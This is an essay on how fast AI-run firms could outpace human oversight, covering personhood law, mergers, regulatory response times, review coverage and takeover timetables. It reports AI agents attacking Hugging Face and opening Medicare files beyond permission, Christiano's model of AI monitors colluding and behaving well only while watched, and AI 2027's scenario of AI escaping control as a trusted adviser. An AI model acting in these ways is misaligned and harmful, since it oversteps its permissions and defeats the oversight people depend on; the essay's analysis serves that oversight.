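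Other states have passed laws to keep AI from becoming a legal person, meaning something that can own property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. Idaho did so in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, and their laws also cover animals and features of nature. The laws don't clearly cover Bayern's technique, in which the legal person is an ordinary company and the AI only makes its decisions. Bayern (2019), in *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law*, calls the result "a very close surrogate" of personhood. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would deny AI personhood and also stop an AI system from owning property or serving as a company's director, officer or manager. Under the bill, a human chief executive could still accept all of an AI's recommendations.

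The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein want instead to give AI systems rights to make contracts, hold property and sue. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) considers a capable AI system whose goals differ from those of its makers. The makers can switch it off or retrain it, so it has a reason to attack them first. They know this, which gives them a reason to switch it off first. As in the prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would prefer peace. Salib and Goldstein argue that with these rights, each side could gain more from a long series of small trades than from a fight that would end them.

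This argument is strongest while people still have something to sell that the AI systems need. A production web that supplied itself would lose little by ending trade with people. Property rights would also let AI systems buy shares in the web directly. But an AI with legal rights could hold its assets openly and answer for them in court, which would make it easier to oversee than an AI hiding behind two companies that own each other.

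### What can owners still do?

Human owners have considerable formal power. They can sell their shares, replace the directors or vote to dissolve the company. Each of these requires some understanding of what the company is doing, and all but selling require agreement among the owners. Selling leaves the company unchanged, and the new owner may know less than the old one. Dissolution would stop the company, but shareholders who voted for it would usually be giving up a profitable business because of harm that fell mostly on others.

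Funds weaken these powers further. Many people own shares only through an index fund, which buys shares in every company on a list, so they can't sell their stake in the steelmaker without selling the rest too. The fund's managers cast the votes, often with help from advisory firms. Suppose, for illustration, that a fund holds shares in 4,000 companies that each put ten questions to a vote every year, and has 50 people to decide how to vote. Each person must make 800 decisions a year, most of them in the few spring months when companies hold their meetings. No fund could plausibly hire enough people to study 4,000 automated firms closely. A fund could use AI to read the proposals, but it would then be relying on AI for advice about whether to restrain automated firms.

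A founder or family with most of the shares can replace the whole board in a day without having to persuade anyone else. The new directors would still need someone to run the company, however, and if no person knew how, they might have to keep the software.

Ownership secures income as long as the firms pay dividends, and it gives the authorities somebody to tax, fine or question. But it doesn't give the owner any knowledge of the business, so shareholders could grow rich from an automated economy for years after they had lost track of what its firms were doing.

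### A mill can change hands before it changes

Buying rivals can concentrate ownership much faster than builders can add capacity. An automated steelmaker with 1% of its industry that repeatedly bought enough rivals to double in size would reach half the industry after about 5.6 doublings. If each round took three months, including negotiation and the 30-day wait, this would take about 17 months. If every round led to a year-long investigation and took 13 months, it would take about six years. These figures are illustrative. The steelmaker would need an enormous amount of money, and the antitrust authorities would almost certainly challenge the last rounds.

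Thirteen months is close to the 1.2-year doubling time calculated from the input-output tables for a fully automated economy. Merger review could therefore limit growth through acquisitions to roughly the pace of very fast construction, but only if officials investigated every round of acquisitions.

Steel mills still have the same furnaces and workers on the day they are sold. Refitting a plant for robots takes months or years, during which a government could still intervene with the help of workers who know how to run it, provided it noticed that the new owner planned to dismiss them. Because ownership can change faster than a plant's operations, the delay could later work against a government. It can nationalise a steelworks overnight, but if no people remember how to operate it, the government will depend on the software already running it.

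### Moving to an easier state

A company that wants to avoid one state's rules can register elsewhere without moving any machines. LoPucki describes four ways. The company can sell its assets to a new company in the other jurisdiction and dissolve, merge into a company there, or convert directly if both jurisdictions allow it. The fourth, available in Delaware and Nevada, lets a foreign company take on American nationality while keeping its original one, so that it can drop either later. Of the eight jurisdictions LoPucki examined outside the United States, six let companies both enter and leave by at least one method, while Japan and China allowed neither.

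Large companies can move their registration to another state within months. In January 2024 a Delaware judge struck down Elon Musk's pay package at Tesla, and in June Tesla's shareholders voted to move its registration to Texas. After other companies had left or threatened to, Delaware's legislature passed a law in March 2025 that gave controlling shareholders more protection from lawsuits. The bill had been introduced about five weeks earlier. Delaware law now shields many of these shareholders' deals with their own companies if independent directors or the other shareholders approve. The European Union took more than three years to turn its AI Act from a proposal into law. A legislature that fears losing companies can therefore loosen its rules far faster than another can write new ones.

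Competition between jurisdictions over company law works more slowly elsewhere. In 1999 the European Court of Justice ruled that Denmark had to accept Centros, a company registered in Britain to avoid Denmark's minimum capital requirement. Germany didn't introduce a company form with a one-euro minimum until 2008. Most companies stay where they are. About two-thirds of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, remain registered in Delaware, where lawyers and lenders know how the courts are likely to rule. Moving can also bring a tax bill, and some contracts and licences don't transfer.

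LoPucki concludes that rules against companies under software control couldn't work until nearly every jurisdiction had adopted them. This is convincing for an online business, which can register anywhere and copy its program to a foreign server, but less convincing for a steelworks. LoPucki accepts that a government can seize any assets left on its territory and set conditions for doing business there, though he notes that governments have mostly chosen to defer to the law of a company's home state. Texas didn't need to know where a data centre's owner was registered before it stopped the connection to the grid. A country could likewise require any company that operates a mine or sells steel there to employ people who understand its operations and can shut them down. A company could avoid that rule only by giving up the mine or the customers.

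## How fast human oversight can notice and respond

Staff who can shut down a mine help only if someone realises in time that it needs shutting down. In the timing test, human response time is the sum of three delays: noticing, deciding and acting. Noticing ends when a person with the power to act learns that something is wrong. Deciding ends when that person, or more often a committee, settles on a remedy. Acting ends when the remedy takes effect. Nobody can measure these delays in an automated economy yet, but recent cases give a rough length for each.

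### The crash of 6 May 2010

On May 6, 2010, American share prices had been falling all day when, at 2:32 p.m., a large investor began selling about $4.1 billion of futures contracts tied to the S&P 500. The investor's program sold faster when others traded more, regardless of price. High-frequency traders, whose software buys and sells within seconds, bought many of the contracts and traded them back and forth. In one 14-second stretch they traded over 27,000 contracts but ended up with only about 200 more than they had before. The Dow Jones index lost about 600 points in five minutes and regained most of them over the next twenty.

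Software responded first, at 2:45:28, when an automatic rule at the Chicago futures exchange paused trading for five seconds. Nobody had time to decide on the pause at that moment, but people had chosen the conditions for it earlier. Duffy (2010), the executive chairman of the exchange's parent company, told the Senate that prices rose by nearly 4% in the three minutes after trading resumed.

Working out what had happened took far longer. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, took twelve days to publish *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* dates the final version to 30 September, 147 days after the crash. Investigators had a lot to read, with Duffy's staff alone working through a period that contained more than 3 million system messages.

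Regulators acted before they had fully explained the crash. On 10 June, 35 days after it, the SEC (2010) approved a five-minute trading pause for any S&P 500 stock that moved 10% within five minutes, and expected exchanges to begin using the rule the next day. Market-wide halts already existed, but the fall on 6 May hadn't been broad enough to trigger them. When the final report came out, Schapiro and Gensler (2010) wrote in *Statement by SEC Chairman Schapiro and CFTC Chairman Gensler* that it reaffirmed the importance of steps the agencies had already taken.

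The full regulatory response took years. According to the SEC's *Investor Bulletin*, the pauses covered other listed stocks from June 2011. In May 2012 the SEC approved a better system, which blocks trades outside a price band instead of reacting to them afterwards, and it scheduled the last stocks to join in October 2013, 41 months after the crash. Prosecutors took until April 2015 to charge a London trader with manipulating the market, and people still disagree about how much his orders contributed to the crash.

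The regulators had advantages that an overseer of automated steelworks might lack. Everyone could see the prices, a few exchanges could stop all trading, and pausing trading in a share for five minutes does very little harm. The SEC already had authority to approve new trading rules. Most importantly, the crash was obviously a problem. In version 1d of *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, by contrast, only well-connected executives and government agencies with surveillance powers at first notice that the DAOs' share of the economy is growing, while everyone else sees free houses and flattering news articles.

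### Two incidents from 2026

From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company whose site developers use to share AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI traced it to its own agents only on 20 July, nine days after it began, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), published on 26 August.

The second incident stayed hidden for longer. On 18 June an OpenAI agent opened files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August, at least six weeks later, and told Australia on 10 September. Australia could not begin its own response until then, 84 days after the agent opened the files. Between ten and forty of those days passed after OpenAI knew, so better detection would have removed only part of the delay.

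OpenAI was unusually well placed to notice because it had built the agents and employed people who understood them. A steelmaker that rented its agents would probably be slower. The known incidents may exaggerate the usual delay, since problems that companies catch within minutes rarely make the news. But they also leave out problems that nobody has found yet, which would raise the average.

### From a bill to a binding rule

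Deciding and acting take longest when overseers need a new law. Most of the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. On 27 July, days before the deadline, an amendment took effect that moved them to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The European Commission had proposed the amendment the previous November, so the postponement took about eight months. That is roughly a tenth of the time the duties themselves will have taken from proposal to taking effect.

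American states have moved faster. New York legislators introduced the RAISE Act, which sets safety and reporting duties for developers of the most advanced AI models, in March 2025. The governor signed it that December, and it takes effect in January 2027, 22 months after its introduction. Illinois will require audits from 2028, so more than a year of AI development will pass before the first is due.

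Legislators often delay a law's starting date so that companies can prepare, and they could shorten that delay in an emergency. But all three laws concern AI systems or their developers, so a legislature worried about companies that run without people would probably have to start with a new bill.

The table compares these delays with the growth of an economy that doubles every 1.2 years, the rate calculated earlier from the industrial accounts. The growth column is illustrative.

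| Delay | Length | Growth in that time |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI traces the Hugging Face attack | 9 days | 1.4% |
| SEC approves the first new trading halts | 35 days | 6% |
| Australia learns about the Medicare files | 84 days | 14% |
| Final report on the flash crash | 147 days | 26% |
| RAISE Act, from bill to force | 22 months | 2.9-fold |
| EU high-risk duties, from proposal to force | 79 to 87 months | 45- to 66-fold |

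Even in such an economy, a regulator that already had the necessary powers could respond before the firms had grown much. If a legislature had to start from nothing, the industry would have multiplied in size by the time the new rules applied. By contrast, an economy growing at 3% a year would grow only about 22% during the EU's shorter wait. Delay can also do harm that doesn't depend on growth. Nine days is a long time if the damage consists of copied files, because nobody can take the copies back.

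### The price of checking

Each of these responses began after someone had checked the right thing. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that the time people have for checking will become the main limit on how much an economy can safely automate.

Catalini and colleagues' model compares the cost to automate a task with the cost for a person to verify that the software did it properly. The cost to automate falls quickly as computing gets cheaper and knowledge accumulates. The cost to verify falls slowly, if at all, because people can only read so fast and need experience to judge what they read. The range of tasks that agents can do therefore grows faster than the range that people can afford to check. The dangerous tasks are those that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify. Catalini and colleagues think chatbots, image generators and short pieces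 of code caught on first because users can judge the results in seconds.

Suppose that checking a purchase contract always costs $32, while having an AI system negotiate it costs $32 this year and the cost halves every year. In five years, the negotiation would cost $1. A firm that dropped the check would cut its contracting costs by half today and by 97% in five years, even though the check would still cost $32.

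For a $40,000 gearbox, $32 is trivial in any year. The pressure to stop checking applies mainly to small decisions that agents make by the thousand, where no single mistake seems worth a person's time. The firm also keeps the savings while suppliers, customers or neighbours bear some of the harm. Catalini and colleagues expect hidden problems to build up this way while measured output keeps rising.

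Their paper presents a theoretical model that assumes how the two costs change over time instead of measuring them. The assumption fits a legal opinion better than a delivery of steel, which a scale can weigh without human judgement. Catalini and colleagues expect monitoring tools and simulated practice to increase what people can verify. It is unclear whether those gains can keep pace with falling automation costs.

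### How reviewers lose their skill

Reviewers may also get worse at the job. Junior staff learn to judge contracts by drafting them, so a firm that automates the drafting stops training its future reviewers. Catalini and colleagues call this the "Missing Junior Loop". Senior staff can speed up the loss of skilled reviewers by turning what they know into training data for the software that replaces them.

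*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that overseeing agents wears down the abilities that oversight requires. When an agent keeps asking for permission to continue and nearly every request is harmless, the user gradually stops reading the requests before approving them, a problem the paper calls approval fatigue. People also tend to accept a machine's suggestion even when it's wrong, and are more likely to agree with it if they see it before forming their own view.

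In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets and the less prepared the operator is when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues find early signs of this among experienced programmers, who treat an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it will do and assume code is correct if it passes its tests. They also describe a possible feedback loop, since developers train AI systems partly on human reactions and careless approvals could teach the next system to do things a careful reviewer would have refused.

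Much of this evidence comes from programming, essay writing and older kinds of automation. It supports the direction of the effect but gives little indication of its speed, and nobody has measured how many years a purchasing department takes to lose its judgement. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that employers rotate reviewers, train them to recognise fatigue and give them regular practice at the underlying work, much as airlines send pilots to simulators. These measures all take working time, so a firm short of reviewers would be tempted to skip them.

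Programming already gives some idea of the extra load. He and colleagues (July 2026) found that the number of code changes each developer authored doubled while people still reviewed the changes. Suppose each developer used to write five changes a week and a colleague needs half an hour to review each one. Reviewing then took each developer two and a half hours a week, and after the doubling it takes five. Two more doublings would bring it to 20 hours, half the working week. A team can absorb the first doubling with some difficulty, but by the third it has to hire reviewers, automate the reviews or skip some of them.

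### When decisions outgrow reviewers

Coverage is the share of decisions needing review that somebody actually reviews, and whatever it leaves out is the oversight gap. If decisions needing review multiply by *d* each year, review multiplies by *r*, and coverage starts at 100%, then after *t* years

coverage = (r ÷ d)^t

Suppose that decisions grow eightfold a year, doubling every four months, while the number of reviewers grows by 25% a year. Coverage falls from 100% to 16% after one year and 2.4% after two. If AI tools enable the reviewers to increase the total amount they review fourfold each year, coverage falls to 50% and then 25%. The table starts from 1,000 decisions, and all the growth rates are illustrative.

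| | Now | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions needing review | 1,000 | 8,000 | 64,000 |
| Reviewed, with 25% more reviewers a year | 1,000 | 1,250 | 1,563 |
| Coverage | 100% | 16% | 2.4% |
| Reviewed, with AI help | 1,000 | 4,000 | 16,000 |
| Coverage | 100% | 50% | 25% |

After two years, the firm can review ten times as many decisions with AI help as without it. But 48,000 decisions still go unreviewed, compared with about 62,000 without AI help.

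Spare capacity delays the decline in review coverage, but not for long. A department that could already review four times its present load would keep full coverage for about nine months without AI help and two years with it.

Eightfold growth is a strong assumption. If decisions only doubled each year, adding 25% more reviewers each year would cover 63% of decisions after one year and 39% after two, and reviewers with the AI tools would have time to spare. Coverage also counts every decision equally, while a sensible overseer would put the riskiest ones first. If a firm could reliably pick out the 2% of decisions that carry nearly all the risk, reviewers could read every one of them even in the worst case in the table. The firm would probably use software to pick them out, though, so its safety would depend on that software.

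### Would a loyal adviser raise the alarm?

Owners might not need to read so much if their AI systems warned them of trouble. A commenter on Critch's post used this idea to argue more broadly against stories in which competing firms destroy humanity without anyone stepping in.

Systems as capable as those in Critch's story should be able to forecast an approaching catastrophe. If developers have solved the alignment problem at least well enough that an AI system won't lie to its own user about the danger, each major power's AI advisers would tell its leaders that everyone was going to die, including them. China, the United States, America's NATO allies and Japan together produce about two-fifths of the world's output and have an even larger share of the AI industry. The leading powers are therefore few enough to reach a deal and strong enough to withstand the losses from slowing down. Their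 motive would resemble the fear of nuclear war more than concern about the climate. The participant allowed one exception, that AI might let small companies or countries match the great powers before the great powers could prevent it.

Loyal advisers could cut the delay in noticing a problem to almost nothing and draft a remedy the same day, which makes them a good answer to scenarios where disaster comes because nobody was paying attention. But someone would still have to build a replacement for an automated food supply, and a hundred boards could all hear the same warning and wait for each other to act. Critch gave at least a 10% chance that rival cultures would keep loosening their control over technology until humans went extinct. The other participant agreed that the United States and China might knowingly take enormous risks even with good advisers, but thought they probably wouldn't.

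The argument also assumes that a loyal adviser is a competent one. Another participant described leaders who see AI outperform them in many fields and wrongly conclude that it must also be good at military bargaining. Their AI systems threaten automatic retaliation and sincerely advise them that this is the safest policy. When a conflict starts, it moves too fast to stop, or the leaders fear that taking back control would lose them the war. The first participant replied that an AI system trusted with that much power should be able to forecast such a risk accurately. That seems likely for dangers with a long record to learn from. But an AI chief executive that is very good at buying ore may have no such record of how forty automated suppliers together affect the electricity grid.

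Keeping a person in the loop gives little protection against a trusted system's mistakes. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* includes two short stories about nuclear-armed countries with systems for detecting attacks. In one, the system retaliates automatically. In the other, officers watch its output and order the retaliation. A false alarm leads to the same war in both stories, because the officers have no information besides the system's output.

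An owner could ask several AI advisers. If three advisers each miss 10% of dangers, and their mistakes are independent, only one danger in a thousand will get past all three. But if half of each adviser's misses come from a blind spot they all share, at least 5% of dangers will get past all three, and adding a hundred more advisers with the same blind spot wouldn't catch them. These numbers are illustrative, but advisers trained on similar data by similar methods are likely to share some blind spots. Catalini and colleagues warn that having AI verify AI can produce false confidence for this reason.

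Shared motives among AI systems would be worse than shared mistakes. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano (2023) expects AI systems to do most of the monitoring of other AI systems, even if things go well. If one misbehaves, the others can report it or stop it. This check could fail if all the most capable systems have the same flaw. Each might behave well as long as people or other systems would catch it, then misbehave once enough of them could succeed together. Christiano compares this to a coup, in which each participant's choice depends on what the others seem likely to do. Penalising small misdeeds might teach the systems to be honest or only to avoid misdeeds that people can detect, and he doesn't know which is more likely.

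Christiano thought this was plausible, with a probability in the tens of percent, and expected experiments to give clear evidence in advance if the danger was real. Owners can also reduce the risk by hiring advisers from different developers and testing them with planted errors. The loyal-adviser argument is therefore a reason to expect faster warnings, provided someone has checked how often the advisers are right and how often they fail together.

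### Overseeing without reading everything

Tax authorities have never read every receipt. They check some returns closely and rely on the threat of a penalty for the rest. Overseers of automated firms could use the same approach, and sampling is much more powerful than the coverage figures suggest. If a fraction *f* of contracts is faulty and a reviewer picks *n* at random, then

chance of finding at least one fault = 1 − (1 − f)^n

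If 1% of a firm's contracts are faulty, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of containing at least one faulty contract, whether the firm signs 8,000 contracts or 8 million. The staff of the purchasing department in the first section checked 250 of its 2,000 weekly contracts. If they chose those 250 at random, they would find a faulty contract in more than nine weeks out of ten at the same fault rate.

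Rare faults are much harder to find this way. If one contract in 10,000 is faulty, a reviewer has to read about 30,000 for a 95% chance of finding a faulty one. Sampling is therefore better at catching sloppy bookkeeping than a single disastrous order. It also depends on the reviewer recognising faults. If 1% of contracts are faulty, a reviewer who reads 300 but misses half the faults has only a 78% chance of catching one, so the loss of skill that Mitchell and colleagues describe would weaken sampling too. Sampling also requires that the firm's software can't predict which contracts a person will read. Some harm, such as a shortage caused by many firms buying the same material, doesn't appear in any one contract.

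Automatic halts can deal with events that happen too fast for sampling to catch. A bank could freeze an agent's payments if its weekly spending tripled, and a grid operator could disconnect a plant that drew more power than its contract allowed. Neither would need to know why it happened. Overseers have to set these limits carefully. Mistaken trades sometimes triggered the first single-stock trading pauses, which is one reason the SEC replaced them with price bands. Limits on sudden changes also miss slow ones. A firm that grew by 5% a month would never trip a limit of 10% a month but would be about 80% larger after a year, so overseers would need limits over several lengths of time.

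A halt only gives people more time to respond. Five seconds was enough for buyers to start returning to the futures market, but a board that has lost track of its company won't catch up even in five days. Some equipment is also hard to stop safely. A blast furnace can suffer serious damage if it cools with iron inside, and the plants it supplies may have to stop as well. Someone also needs the authority to order a halt. The trading pauses worked because they applied on every exchange at once, but Reid and colleagues warn that some of the risks between companies fall outside any existing organisation's responsibility, and that agents can overwhelm human oversight before anyone steps in.

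Liability gives a firm a reason to check its own contracts. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of a firm's contracts contain an error that does $10,000 of damage, with $1,000 falling on the firm and the rest on others. An unchecked contract then causes $100 of damage on average but costs the firm only $10, so the firm will skip a $32 check that would catch the error. If a court would make the firm pay for all the damage, the check becomes worth buying. Officials don't have to read the contracts or know how best to check them. A lawsuit may take years, but the prospect of one can change the firm's behaviour right away. A director's duty to monitor works similarly, but puts the pressure on a person instead of the firm.

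Liability works only if the injured party can identify the firm, prove that it caused the harm and collect the money. If forty firms acting together cause harm, there may be no obvious defendant. A firm with $10 million in assets can't pay for $1 billion of damage, so it has little reason to prevent damage beyond what it can pay. A government could require such firms to carry insurance. Insurers would then have a financial reason to inspect a firm before anything went wrong, and they could refuse to cover one whose operations nobody could explain.

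## Fast, middle and slow timetables for the whole process

The timetables below count years from the point when AI can run an ordinary firm unaided. No AI system can do that yet, so they don't give calendar dates. Every input is illustrative, though most are close to figures in earlier sections.

### Which steps have to wait

First, directors, lenders, insurers and licensing officials have to let firms run without people. Suppose that automated firms produce 1% of all output by the time this legal step is complete.

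Automated firms then gain market share by expanding, by buying rivals, or because owners convert firms they already have. At the same time, builders construct or refit factories, power stations and other heavy equipment so that only machines can run them. Fast contracting widens the growth gap, so it isn't a separate step. The human response can begin at any time and overlaps with everything else.

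In this calculation, people lose sight of the firms when automated firms reach 10% of output. If automated buyers were ten times likelier to choose an automated supplier, they would by then get just over half of their supplies from each other. The share equation gives 2.4 ÷ growth gap as the number of years from 1% to 10%, so

losing sight = legal delay + 2.4 ÷ growth gap

Two conditions have to hold before people lose the power to stop the firms. Automated firms must produce half of output, which takes 4.6 ÷ growth gap years from 1%. Machine-only plant must also grow from 1% to about a third of all the plant that exists today, which takes five doublings. The third is a guess at how much would supply a country's power, fuel, food and freight. Until then, people could take over most of the sites and keep them running. The slower condition sets the date:

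losing the power to stop = legal delay + the longer of (4.6 ÷ growth gap) and (5 × doubling time)

Subtracting the response time from that date gives the latest moment at which overseers could begin and still finish in time.

### Three cases

| | Fast | Middle | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth gap, counting purchases and conversions | 2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Doubling time of machine-only plant | 1.2 years | 2.5 years | 5 years |
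| Legal delay | 6 months | 2 years | 5 years |
| Response time | 2 years | 4 years | 7 years |
| **Losing sight** | **Year 1.7** | **Year 6.8** | **Year 29** |
| Half of output | Year 2.8 | Year 11 | Year 51 |
| A third of today's plant | Year 6.5 | Year 14.5 | Year 30 |
| **Losing the power to stop** | **Year 6.5** | **Year 14.5** | **Year 51** |
| Latest start for a response | Year 4.5 | Year 10.5 | Year 44 |

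The fast case uses the doubling time from the input-output tables and a response time of 22 months, which is how long New York's RAISE Act took. Its growth gap has no precedent. The middle case has a growth gap of 0.5, about the rate at which the ratio of AI-using companies to others has been growing in the Census figures. Its plant doubles slightly faster than robot production does now. Denain and Rivière estimate that robot production doubles in about three years, on average across all types of robot.

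In the slow case, automated firms grow almost entirely by building. Plant that doubles every five years grows at about 0.14 a year, and if the rest of the economy grows at 0.03, the gap is about 0.1. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* explains that the process might take this long because limited computing power slows AI progress, while building times and regulation slow automation. Each small improvement in AI automates a little more of the economy, including chip factories, and the extra chips allow another small improvement. The response time of seven years is roughly what the EU needed for its high-risk duties.

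In all three cases, overseers who waited until the deadline for starting a response would be trying to correct firms they could no longer follow. They would have lost that ability about three years earlier in the fast case and fifteen years earlier in the slow one. If the response in the fast case took seven years instead of two, it would have to begin six months before AI could run a firm.

### Where a rapid gain in share comes from

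With a growth gap of 2, automated firms go from 1% to half of output in 2.3 years. Construction alone would take longer. The firms would have to grow about a hundredfold to match the rest of today's economy. Seven doublings (128-fold) would take about eight years if each took 1.2 years, and 35 years if each took five.

Plant and equipment that doubles every 1.2 years grows less than fourfold in 2.3 years, from 1% of today's total to about 4%. More than nine-tenths of what automated firms control by then must therefore have come from elsewhere, mostly from existing firms that they bought or that the owners automated. Office businesses are a partial exception, because an automated law firm or advertising agency could take its rivals' clients without buying the rivals or building much besides data centres.

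Buying and converting are the steps where the law and owners can intervene. Suppose automated firms gain share only through purchases, and each round of purchases that doubles their size needs a merger investigation and takes 13 months. The growth gap would then fall from 2 to 0.64. In the fast case, even if officials approved every deal, people could follow the firms until year 4.2 instead of year 1.7, and could stop them until year 7.7 instead of year 6.5.

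Merger review wouldn't apply to a company that automated itself. Its board would need no outside permission unless the company held a special licence, and its shareholders might welcome the savings. Slowing conversion would require a different kind of rule, such as one that makes companies keep staff who can operate the plant.

### Which input matters most

The next table starts from the middle case and changes one input at a time, using the values from the other two cases.

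| Change to the middle case | Losing sight | Losing the power to stop | Latest start |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Year 6.8 | Year 14.5 | Year 10.5 |
| Growth gap of 2 | Year 3.2 | Year 14.5 | Year 10.5 |
| Growth gap of 0.1 | Year 26 | Year 48 | Year 44 |
| Plant doubles every 1.2 years | Year 6.8 | Year 11 | Year 7 |
| Plant doubles every 5 years | Year 6.8 | Year 27 | Year 23 |
| Legal delay of 6 months | Year 5.3 | Year 13 | Year 9 |
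| Legal delay of 5 years | Year 9.8 | Year 17.5 | Year 13.5 |
| Response time of 2 years | Year 6.8 | Year 14.5 | Year 12.5 |
| Response time of 7 years | Year 6.8 | Year 14.5 | Year 7.5 |

The growth gap matters most. Lowering it to 0.1 adds more than thirty years before people lose the power to stop the firms. Raising it to 2 halves the time until people lose sight of what the firms are doing, but it doesn't make them lose the power to stop the firms any sooner, because construction is the slower condition and already sets that date. The doubling time of plant has the second-largest effect. Legal delay and response time matter less over these ranges, though they are the two inputs a government controls most directly.

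Three assumptions outside the table could change the results as much as those in it. One is that automated firms start with 1% of output. If they had only 0.01% when the legal delay ended, both dates would be about 2.3 years later in the fast case, 9 years later in the middle case and 46 years later in the slow case, unless conversions made up the difference sooner.

Another assumption is that the doubling time never changes. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) expects robots to become cheaper as manufacturers gain experience. Based on other industries, it estimates that the number of robots would double between one and five times before their growth rate doubled. If the doubling time halves after every three doublings, five doublings take as long as four would at the original pace, and in the middle case year 12 is when people lose the power to stop the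 firms.

The requirement for a third of today's plant is the most doubtful. If a country could no longer shut the firms down once they produced half of its output, for example because they ran its banks and hospitals, the date in the fast case would be year 2.8 instead of 6.5. But people might also keep the power to shut the firms down for longer than the calculation allows. Forethought expects that, before robots can do most physical work, AI will direct human workers through phones and sensors, which could raise physical output about tenfold. Output could therefore double more than three times while people still worked in the factories and could walk out, even if few of them understood the whole plant.

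### A year's delay, early or late

If a government could freeze the entire process for a year, doing so at any time before it lost the power to stop would delay that loss by a year. In the middle case, a freeze beginning in year 2 would also delay losing sight by a year, but one in year 8 would come too late for that. Freezing early would also sacrifice less output. If the freeze stopped the firms' production as well as their expansion, a freeze in year 2 would reduce output by 1%. If overseers started to respond only when they lost sight in year 6.8, and needed four years, the freeze would take effect when automated firms produced 45% of output.

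A partial freeze may not delay the point at which people lose the power to stop. Halting purchases for a year late in the middle case wouldn't delay it, since firms would still be waiting for plant. In the slow case, automated firms gain market share mainly by building, so a year's halt to construction would delay it by about a year.

AI could also improve during the freeze. Suppose a one-year freeze at the start lets developers build better systems, so that the growth gap is 0.6 instead of 0.5 when firms resume. People then lose sight in year 7.0 instead of year 6.8, a delay of about ten weeks. They still keep the power to stop for a full extra year, because better managers don't speed up physical steps such as the setting of concrete.

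*AI 2040*, a scenario from a small forecasting organisation called the AI Futures Project, recommends a much longer delay, which covers AI development itself. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to postpone superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, from 2030 to 2040. Even so, the economy roughly doubles every year and only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. One reader quotes a footnote in which world output grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, which means doubling every 1.3 years. That is almost as fast as plant grows in the fast case, even though the treaty limits robot production. Delaying the most capable AI gives people more time to make it safe, but automated firms could still spread quickly with the AI that the treaty allows.

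### The robot economy in "AI 2027"

The same organisation's earlier scenario, *AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Lifland and others, is faster than any of the three cases. AI surpasses the best humans at every mental task in December 2027. In 2028 the American and Chinese governments waive most regulations in special economic zones, where AI directs people and robots to convert factories. By the end of that year, the zones make a million robots a month. The robot economy would double in about a year on its own, and trade with the human economy makes it grow faster. The zones keep expanding until 2030, when the AI kills nearly everyone.

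Kokotajlo and Lifland explain in their notes that this trade matters most at the beginning, when the robot economy depends on shipments from human industry and can take over a lot of existing equipment. This fits the arithmetic above, in which rapid early growth has to draw on what people have already built. They assume that factories convert about five times as fast as they did in the Second World War because a million superintelligent AIs manage the work, but they say they are very uncertain about that figure.

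They support the one-year doubling with a rough calculation about Tesla's factory in Shanghai. It has 4.5 million square feet of floor space. At the weight per square foot of the Empire State Building, which is probably too high for a car plant, it would weigh roughly 600,000 tons. It makes 750,000 cars a year at about two tons each, or 1.5 million tons, so it produces its own weight in under five months. But most of that weight arrives as steel, glass and parts made by other factories, and car bodies can't make more cars. The input-output tables, which count the suppliers, are better evidence for a doubling time of about a year.

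The scenario also puts the steps in a different order, with people losing the power to stop the AI before the robot economy exists. December 2027 is probably the last month in which they could have kept control. The AI escapes their control by becoming the adviser that officials trust most. If AI could do that, people would lose the power to stop automated firms well before year 6.5, and the time needed to build plant would offer little protection.

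### What the forecasters are dating

The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts several times in 2026. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the final leap to superintelligence would come between late 2027 and mid-2029. They later raised the 65% estimate to about 75%. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so capable that the leading developer would rather dismiss all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming.

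In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two ways of estimating that date, based on how much AI speeds up programmers and on AI companies' revenue. The AI Futures Project also said that its forecasts assume AI develops as fast as technically feasible, without government intervention.

On 5 November, METR reported that AI progress at Anthropic was running at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI's own contribution. Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows progress. With such AI, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Before this update, even the forecaster who expected it soonest had given it only a 50% chance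 of arriving before 2029.

The evidence for the change is hard to check. METR's staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but the company redacted the most important data, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi welcomes the shorter forecasts but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

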